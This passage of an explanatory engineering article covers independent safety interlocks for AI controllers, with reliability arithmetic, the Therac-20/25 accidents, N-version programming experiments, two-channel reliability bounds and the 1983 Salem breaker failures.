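# Independent safety interlocks for AI controllers, and how to keep them working as components degrade

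## What an independent safety interlock is and how it can fail unnoticed

A safety interlock is a device that stops a machine when continuing would be dangerous, whatever the machine's controller commands. A microwave oven, for example, has switches behind its door, and the microwaves stop as soon as somebody releases the latch, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Microwave Ovens*. The switches cut the power on their own, even if the timer is still running.

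An AI controller issues commands to a machine, a process or a computer system, and its behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. For example, an oven maker could replace the timer with a program that has learned from thousands of meals how long to heat whatever the oven's camera shows. The program might well cook better than a timer, but nobody could list in advance everything it would do. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) can find highly effective controllers for complex systems, but that these may behave unstably and cause crashes. Learned perception will never be perfect either, and the methods for proving properties of a program do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. A door switch is simple enough for an engineer to list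 the ways it can fail, which is a good reason not to use machine learning in it.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes AI inside a safety function from a non-AI safety function around equipment that an AI controls. A neural network that watches a press and decides whether a hand is in the way is an example of the first. The oven with a learned cooking program and plain door switches is an example of the second, which is the subject here. When AI is inside the safety function, engineers have to show that the learned model itself is trustworthy, and ISO/IEC notes that some standards forbid the attempt. With a non-AI interlock, they can use long-established methods, but they have to show that the interlock is separate from the controller and still works. The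 Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, expects in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that many AI systems will need this kind of fixed, rule-based protective layer.

### The chain from sensor to final element

An interlock is a chain of three parts: a sensor that detects the dangerous condition, logic that determines whether to act, and a final element that puts the machine into a safe state, such as standing still with the power off. The final element may be a breaker, a valve, a brake, or a contactor (a heavy-duty electrical switch). A demand is an occasion when the interlock has to put the machine into a safe state.

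In the oven, the whole chain fits behind the door latch. The latch presses on switches, the wiring acts as the logic (current flows only if all the switches in the line are closed), and the switch contacts interrupt the supply. In a chemical plant, the same chain may run from a level sensor on a tank, through a computer in a control room, to a valve in a distant pipe. One broken link disables the whole chain, so the failure rates of the links add up.

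### What independence requires

The interlock is independent of the controller if no single fault can both make the controller dangerous and keep the interlock from acting. Housing them in separate boxes does not guarantee this, because a fault in any part they share might do both.

In an example from the International Electrotechnical Commission's guidance for process plants (IEC, 2003), one level sensor serves both a tank's controller and its high-level interlock. If the sensor fails and reads low, the controller opens the inlet valve to raise the level, and the tank begins to overfill. The interlock uses the same false reading and does nothing, so one fault both creates the danger and disables the protection against it. IEC considers a shared sensor difficult to justify even where the required reliability is modest. When the interlock has its own sensor, a copy of its reading may still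 go to the controller through an isolator, so that software can compare the two sensors and raise an alarm when they disagree.

A shared final element causes the same problem at the other end of the chain. If the valve that regulates the flow jams open, the interlock can command it to close, but the valve will not move. Where designers share a valve anyway, the IEC calls for the interlock to override the controller, normally by removing the power source at the valve's actuator. This resolves conflicting commands but does not free a jammed valve.

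With shared logic, the interlock's program runs on the controller's computer, so a crash can stop both, possibly with the outputs frozen at their last values. Each update to an AI controller would also mean work on the machine that runs the interlock. If the controller and interlock share a power supply, one blown fuse can disable both. Whether this does harm depends on whether the interlock needs power to act.

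A shared software team is easier to overlook. If one team writes the programs for both the controller and the interlock and misreads the specification, say by mistaking the unit of a pressure limit, both programs will probably contain the mistake, even on separate computers with separate power supplies. This is a systematic failure, which recurs whenever the same conditions do, and a spare copy of the program has the same defect. A second team is less likely to make the same mistake. The wider principle is diversity, which means performing the same protective function by different physical or logical means.

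Shared maintenance can also make redundant components fail together. A technician who calibrates both sensors against the same faulty gauge makes both read incorrectly. Neglect can do the same, as at the Salem nuclear plant in 1983, where two redundant trip breakers wore out together. IEC recommends using different technologies to guard against common-cause failures, but it also notes that identical equipment makes maintenance errors less likely, particularly when the alternative is something the staff have never used.

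Microwave ovens show how easily a weakness shared by all the interlocks can go unnoticed. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products*, an oven must have at least two interlocks, and the failure of any single component must not disable them all. Miswired ovens still ran with their doors open, as the FDA told manufacturers in *Open Door Operation of Microwave Ovens as a Result of Oven Miswiring*. Swapping certain wires bypassed every interlock and the circuit that monitors them, without any component failing. The FDA suggested terminals that make the swap mechanically impossible, and FDA staff recommended putting one interlock on each side of the supply line, where a single wrong connection is less likely to bypass both.

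### Why some failures show and others stay hidden

A de-energise-to-trip interlock needs power to keep the machine running, so the machine stops if the interlock loses power. The Indian edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on protective electrical systems, gives a motor brake as an example (Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009)). Current through closed contacts holds the brake off, so the brake clamps and stops the motor if the contacts open or somebody cuts the cable.

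An energise-to-trip interlock carries no current until it trips and needs power to act, as the release of a gas fire-extinguishing system often does. A cut cable can therefore disable it without any visible sign. For this reason, IEC suggests separate cables and junction boxes for such systems, and a local manual way to reach the safe state. Designers accept the drawback where a needless stop would be expensive or dangerous, because any loose wire in a de-energise-to-trip circuit causes a spurious trip, in which the interlock acts when there is no danger.

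Engineers classify failures as safe or dangerous and as detected or undetected, as the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* does. The broken wire in the brake circuit is a safe failure, and it is detected because the motor stops. If the contacts weld shut, the failure is dangerous, because current keeps holding the brake off when the brake should clamp. The de-energise-to-trip design doesn't help in this case. The failure also goes unnoticed, because a healthy interlock's contacts are closed too while the motor runs. Most undetected dangerous failures are like this, since an interlock has nothing to do nearly all the time, and until it has to act, a failed one looks the same as a working one.

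The oven's owner tests the switches several times a day by opening the door, but this can miss a fault. The two switches are in series, so if one welds shut, the other still opens and stops the oven. For this reason the Code of Federal Regulations also requires a monitor on at least one of the two interlocks. If that interlock fails, the monitor must make the oven inoperable until somebody repairs it, and the failure must not disable the monitor.

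Industrial relays with positively guided contacts allow a similar check. A rigid link joins the working contact to a second contact that closes only when the working one has opened. If the working contact welds shut, the second cannot close. A monitoring circuit detects this the next time the relay is switched off and keeps the machine stopped. Continuous measurements also help. A level transmitter whose reading rises and falls with the level in the tank gives some evidence that it is working, while an on/off switch waiting for a high level gives none.

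Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic self-checks detect. It is rarely 100%. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives 90% for one common processor self-test, which passes a moving bit pattern through the registers. If a device suffers 0.1 dangerous failures a year and its self-checks catch 90% of them, 0.01 a year go undetected. These stay hidden until a proof test, which is a periodic test meant to find them, or until a demand, when the device has to act.

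### How likely is a hidden failure when the demand comes?

Let λ be the rate of undetected dangerous failures and τ the time between proof tests. If λ is constant, the probability that the device has failed by time t after its last test is 1 − e^(−λt), which for small values is very nearly λt. The probability starts at zero, climbs in a straight line to λτ, and drops back to zero when a technician tests the device and repairs whatever is broken. Over the years this draws a saw-tooth. A demand may come at any point along it, so the figure of interest is the average height of a tooth, the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

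PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

The derivation comes from *Reliability* (2024), a guide by the 61508 Association, an industry group for functional safety. The result also makes sense without the integral, because a fault is equally likely to arise at any time between two tests and therefore goes undetected for half the interval on average.

Suppose a device has a hidden failure rate of λ = 0.01 a year, or one failure per century, and is tested every year. Its PFD is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, so the interlock fails to act on one demand in 200. The PFD would be about 0.0004 with monthly tests and 0.05 with a test every ten years.

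IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for protective functions, with one scale for interlocks that rarely have to act and another for those that often do.

| Level | Average PFD, few demands | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
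| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A PFD of 0.005 lies in the SIL 2 band, but to qualify for SIL 2 an interlock must also have the measures against systematic failures that the standard requires. The formula does not account for those failures.

According to Abrahamsen (2010), the PFD scale applies only where demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice per proof-test interval. An AI controller can push an interlock out of that range because, as the IET guide warns, an AI system may increase the number of demands. ISO/IEC grades uses of AI from level A, inside the safety function, to level D, where segregation prevents any effect on it. Its example for level C is an AI that changes the demand rate. Suppose the example device, with the same hardware and test schedule, now faces a demand every month. A demand will then follow nearly every hidden failure before the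 yearly test finds it, so the interlock will fail when needed almost 0.01 times a year, compared with 0.005 at one demand a year. On the scale for frequent demands, 0.01 a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is SIL 1.

The same arithmetic shows how much protection is lost when the interlock shares the controller's level sensor. Suppose the controller's sensor fails low once in a hundred years. With a separate interlock at a PFD of 0.005, the tank overfills from this cause 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005 times a year, or once in 20,000 years. If the interlock uses the same sensor, the tank overfills every time that sensor fails low. The formula λτ/2 holds only when the demand and the hidden failure are independent.

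The formula also ignores the time a device spends out of service for repair, though this usually matters little. It assumes a perfect proof test, after which the device certainly works. At the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, a test left an independent switch disabled, and for such a device the saw-tooth of failure probability restarts at one instead of zero. The failure rate λ is also uncertain. The 61508 Association notes that site conditions commonly shift failure rates by a factor of up to three in either direction. Tripling 0.005 gives 0.015, which is in the SIL 1 band.

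The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, λ, which describes random faults during a component's useful life but not wear. As springs weaken, grease hardens and contacts erode, λ rises, and a proof test that finds an old breaker working does not reverse the wear. The IEC lets analysts leave age-related failures out of one of the standard reliability measures, on the assumption that the owner maintains the equipment adequately. If poor maintenance lets λ rise from 0.01 to 0.05 failures a year, the true PFD with yearly tests is 0.025, five times the 0.005 still recorded in the plant's safety file.

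## Therac-20 and Therac-25: one software fault, with and without hardware interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against a misdirected beam. On the Therac-25, the maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied on software for much of this protection. The two machines shared some program routines, which contained at least one dangerous fault. The fault killed two patients on the Therac-25 but only blew fuses on the Therac-20. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and US and Canadian regulators' files, but they could learn little about how AECL had developed the software.

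### The turntable and its switches

A medical linear accelerator produces a beam of electrons. It treats shallow tissue with the electrons themselves, after scanning magnets spread the beam over an area large enough to make it safe. For deeper tumours, the beam strikes a target that turns it into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens them out. The filter absorbs so much of the X-rays that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment.

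On the Therac-25, this equipment sat on a turntable that rotated the right set into the beam's path. In a third position, the turntable held a mirror, and a light showed the operator where the beam would land. The beam was never supposed to be on in this position. If the beam ran at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, it reached the patient without the target and filter that make it safe. A typical treatment dose is about 200 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation), but AECL measured 25,000 rads when it reproduced one of the accidents.

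Machines of this kind traditionally had electromechanical interlocks that confirmed the turntable was in place. On the Therac-25, the computer both moved the turntable and checked its position, using a three-bit code from three small switches. As with the overfilling tank's shared level sensor, a false reading could leave the turntable in the wrong place and also pass the check.

The switches came under suspicion after an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed the key to proceed, which was normal practice. After five such pauses the machine locked itself out. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, but they found that a single open circuit on the switch lines changed one bit of the code and could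 make the reported position ambiguous. The plunger that locked the turntable could also extend when the table was far out of position, giving a second false indication.

AECL changed the code so that it would still show the turntable's correct position if any one switch failed, and added a software check of the turntable's movement. It claimed that this made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". Leveson and Turner found that hard to justify, since nobody had confirmed that a switch caused the accident, and they thought a software error more likely. Tolerating a failed switch was an improvement, but the same program still read all three switches. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended adding a potentiometer to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer, and Canada's radiation regulator also asked for one. AECL did not add it until 1987, after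 the sixth accident.

### The data-entry fault

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within a few seconds. Leveson and Turner trace what followed, working from AECL's description of the program:

1. When the cursor first reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, the keyboard routine set a flag to mark data entry as complete. It had stored the chosen mode and energy in a two-byte variable.
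2. The data-entry routine read one byte of this variable, looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the bending magnets. This took about eight seconds, because there were several magnets and the program called a delay subroutine for each.
3. The delay subroutine looked for edits only while a second flag showed that magnet-setting was in progress. It cleared that flag itself at the end of its first run, so the program missed any edit during the later delays.
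4. The operator made her correction in this interval. The screen and the stored variable now showed electrons.
5. A separate routine read the other byte of the variable and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The data-entry routine finished with the magnets, found the completion flag set and passed control to the next phase. It never read the variable again, so the beam settings were still those for X-rays.

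The program appears not to have compared the beam settings with the turntable position. The operator saw "beam ready" and started the treatment. The machine shut down with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a delivered dose of 6 units, out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, and the patient, who was already getting up from the table, received a second overdose. He died five months later. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations produced 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, over an area about a centimetre across.

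The display read low because the concentrated beam had saturated the ion chambers, the instruments that measured the dose. A protective function shut the beam off only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without producing a Malfunction 54, and the clinic put it back into service. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her to reproduce the message, and they found that it depended on typing speed. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type fast. The clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first of these accidents. The operator had become quicker with practice, so she had probably become more likely to finish an edit within eight seconds, although the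 software had not changed.

AECL's first remedy was to have users remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open.

### The counter that skipped a check

A different fault caused the sixth accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the machine waited for the operator to complete the set-up, it ran a test routine several hundred times. Each pass added one to a variable, and another routine checked the turntable only if that variable was not zero. The variable was one byte long, so adding one to its maximum value of 255 returned it to zero. The program therefore skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass.

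The operator had put the turntable in the mirror position to line up the patient, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved it to the treatment position, while the counter stood at zero. The software therefore skipped the check, reported no error, and turned on the full beam without a target or scanning. The patient should have received 86 rads in total but may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He died that April from complications of the overdose. Leveson and Turner report that AECL corrected the fault by setting the counter to a fixed non-zero value on each pass instead of adding one.

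The program started its urgent tasks every tenth of a second. If the test routine ran once per cycle, the check lapsed for a tenth of a second about every 26 seconds. A tester would see something unusual only by giving the command during that interval, with the turntable in the wrong position. The FDA's Ed Miller concluded that testing was unlikely to find all errors that depend on such narrow timing, and that designers must therefore keep such errors from causing a catastrophe.

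AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, with no justification for either figure. Both figures apparently covered only computer hardware failures.

### What the same fault did on the Therac-20

The Therac-20 added a computer to an older machine that could work without one, and it kept that machine's interlocks. Students trained on a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago. Whenever a new class began, fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week, and then the problem might disappear for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist there, Frank Borger, worked out that new students edited the treatment data in unusual ways, and that certain editing sequences coincided with blown fuses. The cause was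 the same software fault as at Tyler.

Unlike the Therac-25, the Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam. When the fault occurred, these circuits kept the beam from turning on, regardless of what the operator had typed, how fast, or what the program had stored as a result. The machines differed in other ways too, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. But both had the faulty software, and Leveson and Turner attribute the absence of injuries on the Therac-20 to its hardware interlocks.

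The interlocks' success also hid the software fault. Each blown fuse looked like a spurious trip, which calls for a new fuse rather than a software investigation. These trips had occurred ever since the centre acquired the machine. If someone had traced one to its cause before 1985, AECL might have corrected the Therac-25 before it injured anyone. Instead, AECL reused Therac-20 routines in a machine without the protective circuits, and its quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the reuse. The years of use without injury were evidence about the software and interlocks together, and the software alone was far less safe than that record suggested.

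Frequent trips do have one advantage, which is that each of them shows the interlock to be working.

In 1987, AECL added the potentiometer, a hardware interlock on the turntable, and a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation without relying on the software. A clinic in Vancouver had already installed its own interlock on the electron gun current, and AECL had called it redundant. Leveson and Turner advise designers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They also warn against treating each accident as one bug to correct, since a complex program will always contain another.

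### When a controller and its interlock fail together

At Tyler, the dose measurement should have revealed the dangerous beam, which was narrow and intense, but the ion chambers could not measure it. An interlock with this weakness may pass every routine test and still fail when the controller fails.

To put numbers on this, let c(x) be the probability that a controller fails in situation x, and g(x) the probability that the interlock fails in the same situation. Suppose that, within any one situation, neither failure makes the other more likely. The probability that both fail there is c(x)g(x). Averaging over all the situations X that may arise, with E for the average, gives

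P(both fail) = E[c(X)g(X)] = E[c(X)] × E[g(X)] + Cov(c(X), g(X))

The second step is the definition of covariance. The covariance is positive if the two tend to fail in the same situations, and negative if each tends to work where the other fails. Multiplying the two average failure probabilities gives the probability that both fail only if the covariance is zero.

Suppose 10% of the situations an AI controller operates in are hard. For a car, these might be foggy nights, when both a learned driving program and a simple obstacle sensor work less reliably.

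| Situations | Share of all | Controller fails | Interlock fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Average | | 0.0109 | 0.0209 | 0.0020 |

The product of the averages is 0.0109 × 0.0209, or about 0.00023. The true probability is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.000001, or about 0.0020, which is nearly nine times as high. The difference, about 0.0018, is the covariance.

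The table also shows why testing an interlock on randomly chosen situations can overstate its reliability. Such a test would give a failure rate of 2% for this interlock. But the interlock is needed when the controller has failed, and most of those situations are hard. Given that the controller has failed, the interlock fails with probability 0.0020/0.0109, or 18%.

Designers can benefit from the covariance by choosing an interlock that fails less often in hard situations than in easy ones. For example, another interlock with the same average failure probability of 0.0209 might fail in 0.001 of hard situations and 0.023 of easy ones. The probability that both fail together is then about 0.00003, a seventh of what the product of their averages predicts. The Therac-20's scanning circuits probably came close to this for the data-entry fault, since a hurried correction at the keyboard did not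 affect their ability to detect a beam that was not scanning.

### Further training can reduce the interlock's benefit

Developers may retrain an AI controller without changing its interlock. Retraining changes how often the controller fails and in which situations, and the interlock's benefit depends on both.

Suppose the controller in the table was produced by further training an earlier version, which failed in 8% of hard situations and 2% of easy ones. The training data, like everyday data, consisted mostly of easy situations. The new version is much better at those and slightly worse at the hard ones.

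| | Earlier version | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Controller fails | 0.026 | 0.0109 |
| Interlock fails, given that the controller has failed | 6% | 18% |
| Both fail | 0.0016 | 0.0020 |

Although the controller now fails less than half as often, the complete system fails about a quarter more often. Nobody has modified the interlock, and its hardware has not degraded. Most of the failures it used to catch no longer occur, and it tends to miss those that remain.

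These numbers are invented to show that the effect is possible, and training may not go this way. If training had halved the failures in both hard and easy situations, joint failures would have halved too. But training could plausibly favour the bad outcome, because developers learn about a controller's mistakes partly from the interlock's trips. If they train the controller to avoid whatever caused a trip, they remove the mistakes that the interlock catches and leave those it misses. The log then shows fewer trips, which looks like progress. To find out whether an update has made the system safer, developers therefore have to test the new controller and the interlock together, in enough hard situations to observe joint failures.

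### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

If the interlock contains software, having a different team write it does not guarantee that the covariance is zero. In the 1980s, many engineers assumed zero covariance in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority result. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

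Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, some 3,000 miles apart, each write a program to the same specification. The program had to judge from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further cases and compared the output with that of a well-tested 28th program.

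Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of these, eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, only about 126 joint failures would have been expected from their individual failure rates. Knight and Leveson's test statistic for this discrepancy was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

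One shared mistake concerned three points on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the angle between the other two is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. In a million cases, the mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. If the failures had been independent, both programs would have failed together about once in 117 million cases, but they did so 37 times in a million. Every joint failure involved programs from both universities, and an earlier experiment had already exposed the specification's ambiguities. It seems that some parts of the problem were hard, and that different people got them wrong in the same way.

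Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected. They argued that the programs were a casual classroom product, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

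In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. They said the Los Angeles study had not tested for independence, and that its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left less room for diversity than their own short specification. They also defended the quality of their programs, which failed in 0.07% of cases on average, a lower rate than any reported in the Los Angeles experiments.

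A later study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, is stronger evidence than these exchanges. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also found that failures were not independent.

The critics were right that small student programs are a narrow base, and Knight and Leveson say that their result might not extend to other applications. Their data still show that using separate authors gave a good deal of protection, though far less than independent failures would have given. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three that vote, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the rate for groups would have been about 0.000001.

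An interlock also differs from an N-version program because it has its own task. A program that only has to detect excessive radiation shares fewer difficult steps with the controller than a second version of the controller would, so their failures would probably overlap less, but the experiment did not measure this. It may be impossible to measure for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at the highest reliability levels.

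The question has become practical again because, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), large language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many implementations of the same specification. There is even less reason to assume independence between two programs from one model than between two written by students on opposite coasts, who had different teachers.

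### A complex channel and one that may be perfect

Engineers can bound the risk without knowing the covariance. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a protective system with two channels, A and B, either of which can bring about the safe state. Channel A is complex and presumably contains faults, so engineers can claim at most that it has a low probability of failure. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analyzed that it may have no faults. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, calls software "perfect" if it will never fail in operation, however long it runs.

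The argument has two cases. If B is perfect, it acts on every demand, and the system never fails. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, namely that B fails every time A does. The system then fails as often as A. Whether B is perfect was settled when its designers finished it, so it cannot depend on which demand happens to arrive. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

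The second factor is the probability that B has any fault, rather than B's failure rate. This removes the covariance because the worst case already allows A and B to fail on exactly the same demands.

Channel A can be an AI controller and channel B a simple interlock. If the controller fails with probability 0.0109 and engineers are 99% sure that the interlock is free of design faults, the joint failure probability is at most 0.0109 × 0.01, or about 0.00011. Retraining the controller changes only the first factor, so the developers have to measure the new failure rate. Unlike in the earlier example, they don't have to check whether the remaining failures are the ones the interlock misses. This is a strong argument for keeping an interlock simple enough to analyse completely.

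The 99% is hard to justify. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) points out that the bound holds for given values of the two probabilities. An assessor is unsure of both, and the doubts may be connected. If the designers have misunderstood the hazard, the controller is probably worse than it seems and the interlock is more likely to have a fault. If, for example, there is a 10% chance of such a misunderstanding, and it would raise the first probability from 0.001 to 0.1 and the second from 0.001 to 0.2, the numbers are the same as in the fog example. The covariance is now in the assessor's beliefs about the machines rather than in the machines themselves, but the result is the same. Multiplying the two average estimates gives 0.00023, while the correct figure, the average of the product, is 0.0020.

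Testing can support a claim of perfection but cannot establish it alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a system that has run for n hours without failure has only about an even chance of running for another n, if nothing else is known about it. Strong prior confidence that it has no faults extends this to about 10n hours. That confidence comes from understanding how the system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning, so they prefer to surround AI components with simpler guards. They acknowledge that the main obstacle is that a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which is hard to do without machine learning. A guard that uses machine learning is no longer simple, and nobody could plausibly call it perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure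 on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement somewhat, to a channel that is "quasi-perfect".

None of this accounts for wear. A correct program stays correct unless someone changes it or its task, but a spring or contact that works when new will eventually fail. Under Rushby's definition, a part that wears out is certain to be imperfect, so the second factor in the bound is one. The bound then equals the controller's own failure probability, as if there were no interlock.

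The solution is to apply the bound to the interlock's design and account for its hardware separately. If hardware failures in the device with a PFD of 0.005 under yearly tests are independent of the controller's failures, the joint failure probability is at most 0.0109 × (0.01 + 0.005), or about 0.00016. With the PFD of 0.025 that results from poor maintenance, the bound rises to 0.00038, and worn hardware contributes more to the risk than doubt about the design. Adding a second, identical device in parallel may not help much, because the two can wear out together, as the trip breakers at Salem did.

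## Salem 1983: two redundant trip breakers that wore out together

Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had two circuit breakers for shutting down its reactor, and opening either was enough. On 22 and 25 February 1983, both stayed closed when the automatic protection system signalled them to open. Operators shut the reactor down by hand each time, and nobody was hurt. The breakers had the same design and the same history of poor maintenance, so the second added much less protection than it seemed to.

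### Two ways to open a breaker

A reactor's control rods stop the chain reaction when they drop into the core. At Salem, the mechanisms that held the rods up needed power, and the two breakers were wired in series on their power supply, so opening either one would cut the power and let the rods fall. Nuclear engineers call this rapid shutdown a trip, or a scram.

William Dircks, a senior official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gave the commissioners a detailed account of the equipment and its failure in *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983). Each breaker had its own logic, which typically signalled a trip when two out of four sensors passed a limit. A latch kept the breaker closed against a strong spring. Lifting a trip bar released the latch, and the spring threw the contacts apart. Two small devices on each breaker could lift the bar.

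| | Undervoltage attachment | Shunt trip |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 48 volts | 125 volts, with battery backup |
| In normal operation | Energised | Not energised |
| Opens the breaker when | It loses power | It receives power |
| Mechanism | Complex latch, little spare force | Simpler, more spare force |
| Responds to the automatic signal | Yes | No |
| Responds to the manual switch | Yes | Yes |

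The undervoltage attachment is a de-energise-to-trip device and the shunt trip is an energise-to-trip device, so only the undervoltage attachment still opens the breaker if its supply fails. But its electromagnet has to hold back a spring for months at a time, which produces heat. A stronger spring would need a stronger magnet and produce more heat, so designers cannot give the device much force. The shunt trip carries current only while it releases the latch, so designers have more freedom over how much force to give it.

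The safety analysis relied on the undervoltage attachment alone. The shunt trip was there for the manual switch.

### Two failures in four days

On 22 February, the reactor was starting up and had reached 20% power when the plant lost part of its electrical supply. The feedwater controls failed, and the water level began to fall in the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The shift supervisor ordered a manual trip, but the operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back on. At almost the same moment, the falling water level set off the automatic trip signal, and neither breaker responded. According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later analysis of both events, the manual trip came about three seconds after the failed automatic one.

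On 25 February, the reactor was starting up again and had reached 12% power. The water level fell to the trip point while operators were controlling it by hand. This time the breakers stayed closed for 25 seconds while the operators checked their instruments and decided to trip the reactor. The manual switch energised the shunt trips, and both breakers opened. The operators had tripped the reactor because of the plant's condition, and took about half an hour to realise that the automatic system had failed.

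The operators had some time to act. Dircks reports that, in the worst case of this kind, the pressure stays within design limits if somebody trips the turbine within about a minute and a half of losing feedwater, even if the reactor keeps running. The NRC later estimated the probability of core damage at 0.0046 for the two events combined. Its general model did not account for the reactor's low power, so the true figure was probably lower.

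### Why nobody noticed the first failure

The rods had dropped on 22 February, so the shutdown looked like a success. The plant's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas (PSE&G), reviewed the event but focused on the manual trip and the electrical fault.

The evidence was in a computer printout that listed events with their times, but a reader had to notice that the breakers had opened seconds after the automatic command, and only after the manual one. PSE&G had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip, and its operating staff were not used to interpreting the times on the printout. The delay was easy to miss, and in *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued on 25 February, the NRC wrote that it could not establish whether the manual or the automatic signal had tripped the reactor three days earlier.

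The control room had other clues, but the operators had not learned to use them. One panel showed which alarm had come first, and they cleared it without noting what had caused the trip signal. They did not know whether a red light meant that the system had demanded a trip or that a breaker had opened. They also distrusted the panel because they had had trouble with neighbouring ones.

On 26 February, after NRC inspectors began asking questions, PSE&G's staff went back to the printout and found the first failure, from 22 February. By then they had restarted the reactor with both breakers in the same condition. A real trip is also a proof test, and both breakers had failed it. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-18* (1983), a thorough review that included the event recorder could have revealed the problem.

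There had been earlier warnings at Salem's second reactor, which used the same type of breaker. One of its two breakers failed a test in August 1982. On 6 January 1983, the other stayed closed during a real trip, and its partner shut the reactor down, as NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* describes. With two breakers, a single failure does no immediate harm, but it leaves the plant depending on a breaker that may have the same fault.

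### What made the latches stick

Each undervoltage attachment had its own small latch, which had to slide off a pin before the spring could lift the trip bar. PSE&G, Westinghouse (which had supplied the breakers) and the NRC all suspected friction. It could have held the latch on its pin or left the spring with too little force to lift the bar.

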